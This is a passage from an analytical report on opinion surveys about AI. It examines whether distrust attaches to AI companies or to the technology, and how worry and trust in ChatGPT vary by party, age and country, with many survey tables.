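| Schools and universities | −3 |
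| Your employer | −6 |
| Banks and financial institutions | −7 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| Social media platforms | −23 |
| The federal government | −28 |

The scores span 44 points, so distrust clearly depends on who is using AI. Someone who objected only to the technology would presumably distrust everyone's use of it about equally. But the scores also weaken the claim about companies, because AI companies come in the middle of the list. Americans were twice as negative about AI use by the federal government, which doesn't make chatbots, as about use by AI companies. They trusted themselves and the people they know, were almost evenly divided about hospitals and schools, and were more negative about large, distant institutions of every kind.

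The technology also differs from row to row. A hospital might use AI to read scans, while the federal government might use it to decide whose tax return to investigate. Respondents may even have rated the institutions and ignored the AI. The federal government might still have come last if Morning Consult had asked who could be trusted to use a technology unrelated to AI responsibly. The +16 that respondents gave themselves is weak evidence of trust in AI, because people usually think well of their own judgement.

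Trust in AI companies differed by income. Adults earning at least $100,000 gave the companies a net score of +11, while those earning less than $50,000 gave them −22. Laughlin reports that higher-income and urban adults were the only groups that trusted AI companies on balance.

A much larger survey found that people trusted AI companies the least to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic, an AI company, paid for the survey and published the results (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies with these decisions, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

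Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little people trust it and its competitors. But it chose the questions and presents the results next to its own policy proposals, which include compulsory independent safety tests for the most advanced models. A finding that the public wants outsiders to supervise AI companies supports those proposals. The sample came from YouGov's opt-in panel, so its large size doesn't make it representative.

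AI companies ranked above the federal government in Morning Consult's survey and below it in Anthropic's, probably because the questions differed. Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly, while Anthropic asked who should be trusted with decisions about AI's development. People can like a company's products and still not want it to make those decisions, so the 15% in Anthropic's survey is good evidence that Americans don't want the companies in charge, but poor evidence of what they think of the companies' products.

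Americans already trusted experts more than companies or the government on AI before ChatGPT was released. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports how much the American public trusted various bodies to develop and use AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). University researchers averaged 1.56, technology companies 1.33 and the US government 1.05, all below the score of 2 that meant "a fair amount of trust".

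Another result in Anthropic's survey suggests that distrust of companies is only part of why people object to AI. Respondents judged how well AI could perform fourteen kinds of work and then said how much AI they would like in their own jobs. For most tasks, a majority wanted none. Even for research and data analysis, which they thought AI did best, nearly half wanted none. Some may have been thinking of what their employer would do next, but people who think AI does a task well and still don't want it in their own work are probably objecting to more than the company that sells it.

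### Whether trust in companies and worry about AI move together

Bentley University and Gallup have asked about both AI's harms and trust in businesses since 2023, so the two trends can be compared. Bentley University reports that the share of people who trust businesses rose 10 points from 2023 to 2025, to 31%.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
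| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |

Both measures improved up to 2025 and then worsened, as the claim predicts. By 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was almost back to its 2023 level, but trust in businesses to use AI was still 6 points above its 2023 level, after gaining 10 by 2025.

The recent fall in trust is fairly small and probably only just outside the margin of error. Gallup describes it as not large.

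Young adults account for much of the fall in trust in businesses. Among people under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In the same year, the share of this group who thought AI did more harm than good rose by a similar amount, 11 points.

Among adults 30 and older, trust in businesses fell only from about 31% to 29%, while the share seeing more harm than good from AI rose by about 7 points. These estimates assume that adults under 30 are a fifth of the population, and they are rough because they come from rounded percentages. They suggest that most of the people whose view of AI worsened in 2026 had not lost much trust in businesses.

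Gallup's question is also limited because "businesses" covers far more than the firms that make AI. Respondents might think of a bank that uses AI to turn down loans, or a restaurant chain that uses it to take orders. A person could lose trust in such businesses and keep a high opinion of an AI developer such as Google DeepMind.

#### Brands, products and AI in general

Morning Consult's questions about AI brands come closer to measuring trust in the companies. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in early 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust in AI itself also fell over roughly the same winter, as the share of people who didn't trust it at all rose.

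The fall in brand trust looks minor when measured over a full year. Between April 2025 and April 2026, seven of the ten brands lost net trust and three gained it, with an average loss of 1.4 points across all ten. Google's Gemini gained 6 points, while Elon Musk's xAI lost 5.5.

Many Americans also don't know enough about some of these companies to dislike them. In spring 2026, 73% had no opinion of Anthropic and 80% had no opinion of xAI. People can still distrust "AI companies" or "big tech" as a class without knowing the names. More people had an opinion of OpenAI (56%) and Meta AI (68%), and those opinions could affect what they think of AI.

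ChatGPT and OpenAI allow a more direct comparison between a product and its maker. Laughlin puts ChatGPT's net trust among Americans at 18. OpenAI's is only 9, with 32% trusting it and 23% distrusting it. This looks like good evidence that people trust the tool more than the company.

But much of the gap could come from familiarity. The 44% with no opinion of OpenAI pull its net score towards zero. If they all formed opinions and split the same way as everyone else, OpenAI's net score would be about 16, close to ChatGPT's. ChatGPT is probably better known, so it would have a higher net score even if people thought equally well of both. Morning Consult could settle this by reporting both scores for only the people who have an opinion of each.

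Distrust of the brands doesn't necessarily mean people reject the technology either. Morning Consult ranks 198 kinds of product by how much people who have heard of the brands distrust them, and AI comes tenth, slightly below prescription medicines. Many Americans distrust drug companies but still take medicine.

#### How the parties changed places on the companies

Republicans now think better of AI companies than Democrats do. In early 2024, Edelman found that 38% of Democrats trusted AI companies, compared with 25% of independents and 24% of Republicans. The Harris Poll (2026) reports that technology companies had better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans throughout the last decade, but that this order has steadily reversed since 2024.

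Harris's evidence is the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking of the 100 most visible companies in the United States. In February and March 2026, 18,523 people each rated two companies familiar to them on six aspects of reputation. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

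Morning Consult also found a widening gap between the parties. Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from more than 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Gallup also found that Republicans are the most trusting group, but in its surveys their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group. Some Republicans may admire the companies that build AI but dislike what insurers or employers do with it. The fall may also be partly chance, because 6 points is close to the margin of error for a change in a group of that size.

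The party reversal seems to have gone further on AI companies than on AI itself. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were barely more pessimistic than Republicans about AI's overall impact on the country. Many Democrats must therefore have come to think worse of AI companies without becoming more pessimistic than Republicans about AI itself.

Anthropic is the only AI company that hasn't become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. Its party gap in the Axios Harris Poll was 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios connects this with a dispute earlier in 2026, when Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI make similar products, so if the difference between their party gaps is real, it must come mainly from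 what people think of the companies rather than of AI.

That result has two limitations. About 325 people rated each company, perhaps 100 to 150 from each party, so small gaps mean little. People also rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with. Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic, so its score reflects the views of an unusually well-informed minority, who may have followed the quarrel closely.

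### The reasons people give

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked a random half of them, 1,515 people, to give the main reason in their own words, and researchers sorted the answers into categories. The table shows some of the results from *American Trends Panel W173* (2025).

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share |
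|---|---|
| Makes people dependent on AI, lazy or less thoughtful | 22% |
| Hard to tell what is real, including deepfakes | 11% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes, such as scams | 11% |
| AI taking over | 9% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| No control over AI | 8% |
| AI is unproven, don't trust it | 6% |
| Don't trust tech companies | 2% |

Only 2%, or about 30 people, gave distrust of technology companies as their reason, as did 1% of the 421 people who explained why they thought AI's benefits were low. If the public's real objection were to the companies, more people would probably have said so.

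Pew's report combines the 2% with the people who don't trust AI itself and the 1% who don't trust the data into one category, "Don't trust AI or tech companies", at 9%. The combined figure doesn't show whether people distrust AI or the companies, so a reader who sees only that figure could cite it as evidence of either.

More seriously, people usually answer a question about risk by naming a harm, without saying who they think will cause it. Someone who wrote "job loss" may have pictured executives replacing staff to raise profits, and someone who wrote that nobody controls AI may have meant that nobody controls OpenAI. If every answer about jobs, lack of control, privacy, data, inequality and the environment was really a complaint about companies, the total would be at most 27%, and probably less, because some people gave more than one reason. That is far more than 2%, but it still leaves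 out the most common answer, that AI makes people lazy and dependent. Most people who give this answer are probably thinking of what happens to the user, though a critic could blame companies for that too, since they design chatbots to be used as much as possible.

Other polls show that many Americans do connect these harms with the companies' intentions. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why AI companies were encouraging people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they also wanted to make medical and scientific advances and to simplify people's tasks. People who believe that companies are promoting AI to replace workers are likely to blame them for job losses.

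Morning Consult gave people a list of statements about American AI companies and asked which ones they agreed with. The most common criticisms were about the companies' products, with 39% agreeing that people have used the products to spread misinformation and 38% that the products threaten jobs. Fewer people criticized the companies' character, with about 31% agreeing that the companies put profit before the public good and 28% that untrustworthy people run them. Only 12% thought the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy.

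While 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, only 2% of Pew's respondents mentioned distrust of the companies when asked an open question. Both results can be right, because a list includes complaints that people agree with but wouldn't have thought of. An open question shows what comes to mind first, and for most people who think AI is risky, that isn't distrust of the companies.

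Pew could learn more from its existing answers if it also sorted them by whom or what each person blames, such as companies, employers, criminals, the government, users or the machines themselves. Many answers would be too short to classify, but a follow-up question asking who is most responsible for the risk would solve that problem.

### Which distrust comes first

Even if distrust of companies and worry about AI always went together, this wouldn't show that one causes the other. Distrust of a company could make people distrust its products, as when they avoid an app because of who owns it, or distrust of the products could make them distrust the company. People who distrust most things would also distrust both, without either attitude causing the other.

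There is some evidence that people distrust AI itself, and some that they distrust the companies that make it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* is based on interviews about an AI tool to support decisions during labour and birth. Participants thought that the institution behind the tool affected whether they could trust it. Almost all associated university researchers with public benefit and private companies with profit, so they preferred AI from universities.

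Professional researchers gave similar answers about chatbots. In *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), 55% of 655 researchers said that their view of a language model's benefits and risks would depend on whether a non-profit or a for-profit organisation had made it. Of those who added a comment, 59% preferred non-profit or open-source models and 3% preferred commercial ones. Researchers aren't typical of the public, and asking whether ownership matters encourages people to say that it does, though 45% still said it made no difference.

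Distrust of AI can also lead people to distrust the companies that use it. After asking Americans about AI in advertising, Gallup concluded that the way businesses use AI may influence what people think of those businesses. People were fairly comfortable with AI as a creative tool, but less so when it replaced human faces and voices. A company might therefore become less popular if it put an artificial actor in its advertisements.

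A general suspicion of large companies could explain both attitudes. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who call big business the biggest future threat to the country rose from 26% in 2016 to 37% at the end of 2025. Axios (2026) reports that Democrats and independents drove the increase. But respondents had to choose between big business, big government and big labour, and the share choosing government fell by 10 points over the same period. Some people may have switched to business because they had become less afraid of government. Bentley University also found that the share of Americans who think businesses have a positive impact rose by 10 points between 2022 and 2025, which doesn't suggest growing hostility to business.

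Distrust of institutions might either worsen or improve people's opinions of AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes both possibilities. People who trust institutions may welcome AI because they expect those institutions to manage it well. Others may welcome it because they distrust institutions and hope that a machine will be fairer than a biased official.

Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries. Optimism about science and technology in general best predicted whether people thought AI was good for humanity. Trust in particular institutions mattered in only some countries. This suggests people's view of AI depends at least partly on their view of technology, regardless of who makes it.

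Some questionnaires combine distrust of technology with distrust of the companies that make it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, describe an earlier measure of "techno-skepticism" that strongly predicted people's support for AI. Its statements included that new technologies are more about profits than about improving lives, and that the respondent felt uncomfortable about new technologies. The first is a complaint about companies and the second is about technology, so a single score for both can't show which attitude accounted for the prediction.

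#### Measuring the two separately

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured trust in the AI industry and trust in the technology separately, using an online survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured trust in the industry by combining answers to three questions about whether people trusted AI companies, trusted the creators of large language models to put safety before profits, and trusted AI's creators to control all versions of it. For the technology, they asked how much people trusted chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

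On scales from 1 to 7, trust in the industry averaged 3.34 and trust in the technology 3.91. The Collective Intelligence Project describes a difference in the same direction, but both averages here are below the midpoint of 4, so they don't show that these people trusted the tools.

The two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bullock and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.9 or more would have meant that the questions were measuring the same thing. Short sets of questions measure attitudes imprecisely, however, and this makes correlations look weaker than they are. The usual correction, using the reliability figures in the paper (0.76 and 0.90), gives

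0.67 / √(0.76 × 0.90) = 0.81

The two attitudes are therefore distinct but very closely related, though part of the overlap may come from the survey questions. One of the industry questions asked whether creators can control AI, which depends on the technology as well as on the creators. Another introduced companies as one of the "many different parts" of AI systems, which encourages people to think of AI and the companies together.

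Bullock and colleagues then tested how well each kind of trust predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), when trust rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

| | Slowing AI down | Banning advanced AI |
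|---|---|---|
| Trust in the industry | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| Trust in the technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| Trust in the industry, allowing for perceived risk | −0.14 | No clear effect |
| Trust in the technology, allowing for perceived risk | −0.18 | −0.16 |

People who distrusted the companies were more likely to want a slowdown, even when they trusted the technology as much as others did. Distrust of the technology also mattered, and it mattered much more for support for bans. Americans who wanted to ban superhuman AI seem to have objected mainly to the AI itself. These results are the best direct evidence that the public objects to both the companies and the technology.

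The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Once the researchers allowed for how risky people thought AI was, trust in the industry no longer predicted support for bans. Trust may have no effect, or distrust of the companies may make people think AI is risky, in which case allowing for risk removes part of the effect being studied. Bullock and colleagues say their data can't show what causes what. They collected it all in one survey, shortly after ChatGPT made most of these questions relevant to the public.

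Other studies have found less of a role for trust in companies. Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to support regulation. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), based on a June 2018 survey of Americans, found that people's trust in various organisations to develop or manage AI didn't predict whether they supported developing it. But earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions behind a technology were more likely to support it.

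The 2018 result may be out of date. Few people had then used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, and most would have struggled to name an AI company, so they had little reason to connect AI with the companies that make it. The contrast with the seven-country survey probably comes from the different questions asked. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation at all, and most people agreed that it does, whatever they thought of technology firms. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI down, which is more divisive and would cost the companies more.

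### Experiments that change the owner

An experiment could separate distrust of AI from distrust of the companies that make it by describing the same AI system to everyone and changing only who owns it. If people trusted the system much less when a technology company owned it, the difference would have to come from the owner. Several experiments come close to this design, but none matches it exactly.

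In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho gave people short descriptions of companies that make AI and varied the companies' characteristics, such as their benevolence and the quality of their data. Openness and communication with the public increased trust in the companies. The experiment shows how a company can improve its reputation, but it did not measure whether people would then trust its AI more.

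Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, tested how the institution behind an AI system affects trust and support. They described uses of AI in policing to 4,200 people and varied three features of the institutional setting. The design nearly suits this section's question, but all of the institutions were public, so the results don't cover private companies.

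Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, whether the aim was safety or innovation, and whether the rules were national or international. People cared more about the purpose of the rules than about who was in charge. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Putting governments in charge instead of firms made about a quarter as much difference, and no clear difference for AI in the workplace. People in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. These choices don't directly measure distrust of AI companies, because a person could want governments to regulate AI whoever owned it.

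Other researchers have varied the technology but not who owns it. Brookings describes an experiment on a probability panel in which researchers randomly assigned people to read about advances in AI or about advances that didn't involve AI. This comparison can show whether people react differently to AI than to other new technology, but not whether their reaction to AI depends on who makes it.

The most useful model comes from medicine. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of clinic visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits differed at random in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from and who had approved it.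 Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure the effect of each one.

| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | +32.5 points |
| Clinician present | +18.4 points |
| AI learned from data representative of the US population (compared with no information) | +11.9 points |
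| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | +7.8 points |

People cared most about how well the AI worked, but when accuracy was the same, approval by an institution they had heard of also mattered. The owner's name might plausibly matter too. Bracic and colleagues didn't include the owner in their descriptions of the AI, though they could easily have added it.

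An experiment to separate distrust of AI from distrust of the companies that make it would need to vary both the technology and who runs the service. Researchers could describe a service that helps people check whether they qualify for a tax refund. A random half of the sample would read that it uses AI, and the other half that it uses ordinary software with fixed rules. Within each half, some people would read that a university runs the service and others that a large technology company does. Everyone would then say whether they would rely on it. Suppose the results came out like this.

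| Would rely on the service | Run by a university | Run by a technology company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 70% | 60% |
| AI | 55% | 35% |

In this invented example, people object to both AI and companies. The university's AI scores 15 points lower than its ordinary software, and distrust of companies can't explain that gap. Ordinary software scores 10 points lower when a company owns it, so people also object to companies when no AI is involved. Company ownership lowers AI's score by 20 points, twice as much as it lowers ordinary software's, so people are especially wary of AI owned by a company.

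The sample would have to be large. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error is about 3 points for the average effect of AI or of ownership. It is about 6 points for the extra wariness of company-owned AI, because that is a difference between two differences. Weighting would increase both margins. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with 250 in each group, would double them and could easily miss the result.

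The descriptions would also have to state how accurate the service is and what happens to people's data. Otherwise, people might assume that a technology company writes better software than a university, or that it sells their data, and their answers would reflect these guesses as well as their opinion of the owner. Researchers would probably also want to name real companies, because "a technology company" may suggest Meta to one person and a local start-up to another. The party differences over OpenAI suggest that a company's name could have opposite effects on Republicans and Democrats.

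An experiment about a tax service would still provide little evidence about how people see AI's effect on society, which worries them more than its effect on themselves. Gallup could test this by asking a random half of its sample its usual question, whether AI does more harm than good, and asking the other half whether AI would do more harm than good if universities and public laboratories developed it instead of companies. People aren't very good at predicting how they would feel in circumstances they have never seen. But if 39% answered "more harm" to the first version and nearly as many did to the second, it would be hard to argue that people object to the companies rather than to AI itself.

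## Whether distrust is rising in other countries

Americans are among the most worried about AI, but there is little evidence that worry is rising across the rest of the world. Many international polls have been run only once, and those that are repeated often change which countries they include. On the questions that have been repeated, nervousness has barely changed overall since 2024, and trust in the best-known chatbot has grown in most of the countries with data.

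### Where people worry most

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's concerned-or-excited question in 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and took the American figures from its June survey. The country medians were 34% for "more concerned", 42% for "equally concerned and excited" and 16% for "more excited".

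The United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, at 50%, followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%). These five countries are effectively tied, because about 1,200 people were interviewed in each country outside the United States and gaps of up to 3 points could be due to chance. Concern was more common than excitement in 23 of the 25 countries.

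| Country | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer | More concerned, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 83% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 75% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 63% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 55% |
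| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 42% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 54% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 42% |

Two larger surveys, each covering 37 countries, came out within a week of each other in September 2026 with contrasting headlines. Pew found pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*), with more people feeling positive than negative about it in 34 of the countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

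Both surveys can be right, because someone can feel good about AI overall and still expect it to eliminate jobs. They also agree on where people worry more. Lippert finds concern especially widespread in high-income countries, and Diego-Rosell finds high levels of worry in Western countries.

### How far countries can be compared

Some of the differences between countries come from how people answer surveys. In South Korea, 61% chose Pew's middle option. They may have mixed feelings about AI, or Koreans may be more reluctant than Americans to choose a side on any subject. In Japan, only 28% were mainly concerned, but among people who took a side, the mainly concerned outnumbered the mainly excited by almost two to one.

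A country also looks less worried when many people don't answer the question. In India, a quarter of respondents gave none of Pew's three answers. The share who were mainly concerned was 19% of all respondents, but 26% of those who gave an answer. Counting only people who answered in both countries, India's share is still far below that of the United States, but the gap shrinks from 31 points to 25.

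Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and face to face in ten. It used online panels only in the United States and Australia, which ranked first and third for concern. People may express more concern when they fill in a form alone than when they talk to an interviewer, which would exaggerate how unusual Americans are. But the survey method can't fully explain the American result, because Italians answered by telephone and were just as worried.

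Translation also makes countries harder to compare. "Concerned" can mean anything from mild interest to alarm, and if a translator picks a stronger word, fewer people will probably agree with it. Comparing countries that share a language gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In Britain, 39% of people were mainly concerned, compared with 50% in the United States, a gap that translation can't explain.

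Online samples are the most serious problem in poorer countries, where many people are rarely or never online. Morning Consult, which uses such samples, reports net trust in ChatGPT of 72.5 in India, which means at least 72.5% of its sample trusted ChatGPT. Yet when Pew interviewed Indians face to face in early 2025, fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI. Awareness has probably grown since, but Morning Consult's sample is very unlikely to be representative of the whole country. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI, so online samples tend to overstate these countries' enthusiasm.

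### What has changed since 2022

Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022, which makes its AI Monitor one of the few international surveys that track changes over time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the changes up to 2025 as modest. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 2 points between 2024 and 2025, to 52%, while optimism also increased. In the latest survey, the average share who were nervous was 50%, the same as in 2024, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

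Even these small changes may not reflect a shift in opinion, because the list of countries has changed. The 2025 survey covered 30 countries and the latest covers 32. If Ipsos kept all 30 and added two in which only about 35% of people were nervous, the average could fall from 52% to 50%, after rounding, even if opinion in the original countries stayed the same. Tracking one country at a time avoids this problem. In Britain, the latest survey found 62% of people nervous and 29% excited, so Britons are about as nervous as Americans were in 2025 (64%).

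Pew's 2026 survey is better evidence that worry has risen outside the United States. Lippert reports growing awareness of AI and "growing concern in some places", so the reported rise in concern is limited to certain countries.

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) includes evidence about Southeast Asia that is hard to interpret as a trend in trust. It calls the region's countries among the most optimistic in the world and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Malaysia had the largest increase since 2024. But someone who expects to lose their job to AI would also agree that it will profoundly change their life.

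### Trust in ChatGPT

Morning Consult has the most detailed trend data, though they measure trust in a brand rather than in AI generally. Laughlin compares net trust in ChatGPT in 15 countries between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Country | Change in net trust, ChatGPT | Change in net trust, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | +11.0 | +19.6 |
| India | +9.9 | +22.3 |
| Brazil | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| Vietnam | +5.7 | +31.2 |
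| South Korea | +4.9 | +26.2 |
| France | +4.7 | +9.6 |
| Sweden | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| United Kingdom | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| Germany | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| Spain | +4.0 | +15.8 |
| Italy | +3.7 | +10.4 |
| Poland | +2.4 | +5.8 |
| United States | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| Canada | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| Australia | −6.5 | +3.2 |

Trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries. If rises and falls were equally likely, 12 or more countries would show a rise less than 2% of the time. The changes in individual countries are less certain. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand in each country. With 1,000 people, the margin of error for a change in the net score would be a little over 6 points. Even with 5,000, the American fall of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance.

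The figures only partly support Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is concentrated in the English-speaking developed world. Net trust in ChatGPT rose as much in Britain as in Sweden, and it was lower in Sweden (10.5) and the Netherlands (10.0) than in Britain (11.2) or the United States (18.0).

More importantly, Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing, which is different from asking whether they trust AI. In the United States, Canada and Australia, ChatGPT lost trust while Gemini gained it, so neither change shows how opinion of AI in general has moved. Some people may have switched from one product to the other.

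A popular brand's net score can also rise simply because more people get to know it. This may have happened in Japan, where the share of people using ChatGPT rose by 15.5 percentage points in a year and trust rose with it.

People in countries more worried about AI tend to trust ChatGPT less, but the exceptions are too large for one measure to replace the other. Across the 21 countries in both Pew's and Morning Consult's surveys, the correlation between the share mainly concerned about AI and net trust in ChatGPT is about −0.5. Brazilians were among the most worried in Pew's survey, yet Brazil had the fourth-highest net trust in ChatGPT of the 28 countries that Morning Consult tracks, at 55.5. Swedes were much less worried than Brazilians but trusted ChatGPT far less.

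### Young and old

In most countries, older people worry about AI more than younger people do. Poushter and colleagues found a significant difference in 19 of the 25 countries, always in that direction. The table shows the share of people in eight of these countries who were more concerned than excited.

| Country | 18–34 | 50 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18% | 59% | 41 |
| Brazil | 32% | 60% | 28 |
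| Italy | 34% | 58% | 24 |
| Japan | 14% | 38% | 24 |
| Australia | 42% | 57% | 15 |
| Canada | 36% | 51% | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 46% | 15 |
| United States | 47% | 54% | 7 |

The age gap in the United States was the smallest of the 19 countries. Americans over 50 were less worried than people of that age in Brazil, Greece, Italy or Australia, but Americans under 35 were more worried than young adults in any other country. The United States was near the top of Pew's ranking because of its young people.

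Some of the six remaining countries, such as Kenya and South Korea, may have age gaps just as small. Pew interviewed over 5,000 Americans, enough to detect a 7-point difference between age groups, but a sample of 1,200 is usually too small to detect one.

Age differences in trust in ChatGPT look similar. People over 65 were the least trusting age group in 23 of the 26 countries where Laughlin gives figures for them. The exceptions were India, South Korea and Turkey. (Laughlin's commentary names Thailand instead of India, but the figures don't support that.) Net trust was about 21 points lower among people over 65 than among adults under 30 in Britain, France and Germany, but less than 3 points lower in the United States.

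Young Americans' views of AI are closer to those of their elders than young adults' views are in Britain, Australia and Canada. In all four countries, though, people under 30 trusted ChatGPT 8 to 14 points less than people aged 30 to 44. In France and Germany, the two groups were about level.

It isn't clear whether young people elsewhere are also becoming more worried. In the United States, the age gap closed because worry rose among the young, and Pew Research Center found that it was still rising in June 2026. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found similar fears about jobs among younger workers, but that finding doesn't show whether those fears are growing.

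### Why some countries worry more

Income is the most common explanation for the differences between countries. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, reports that people in high-income countries are more likely than people in middle-income ones to expect AI to reduce jobs. One plausible reason is that rich countries have more of the office work that chatbots can do. Another is that people in fast-growing economies have seen new technology and higher living standards arrive together, and expect the same of AI.

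National income explained little of the difference between countries in overall worry about AI in 2025. In Pew's 25-country survey, the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. Excluding people who gave no answer, the figures are about 37% and 34%. People in wealthy South Korea, Japan and Germany were less worried than people in most countries surveyed, while people in Brazil, a much poorer country, were nearly as worried as Americans.

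Greater awareness of AI in rich countries doesn't explain their worry either. Awareness is strongly correlated with national income (0.81 in Pew's data), but within many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of them were mainly excited, compared with 19% of people who had heard a little. If awareness were all that mattered, people in rich countries should be more excited than people elsewhere.

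Trust in institutions fits the data somewhat better. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In four of the five most worried countries, fewer than half did: 22% in Greece, 36% in Brazil, 37% in Italy and 44% in the United States, compared with 89% in India.

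Across all 25 countries, the correlation between trust in one's own country to regulate AI and the share of people mainly concerned about AI is about −0.5, or −0.4 without India. Australia and Canada are clear exceptions, as nearly two-thirds of people there trusted their country to regulate AI, yet they were among the most worried. The Japanese had little trust in their country's regulation and little worry. It is also uncertain which attitude comes first. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Greeks who think AI is harmless may trust the government to regulate it because they see little that needs regulating.

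A third explanation is that Americans are more exposed to the AI industry than anyone else. They see its data centres being built, hear its executives' warnings and watch their politicians argue about it. This could help explain why young Americans are unusual, but it can't explain why Italians and Greeks, who have no comparable industry, were about as worried.

The difference between Asia and the West is older than ChatGPT, so recent events can't explain all of it either. Pew Research Center's *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* reported on an earlier survey, in which majorities in most of the Asian publics surveyed already considered AI good for society.

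Researchers have done little to test these explanations against each other. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared several countries. Comparing countries at a single date also can't show why opinion changes. National income and trust in government usually change slowly, so they are more likely to explain why Indians worry less than Americans do than why trust in ChatGPT fell in Australia within a year.
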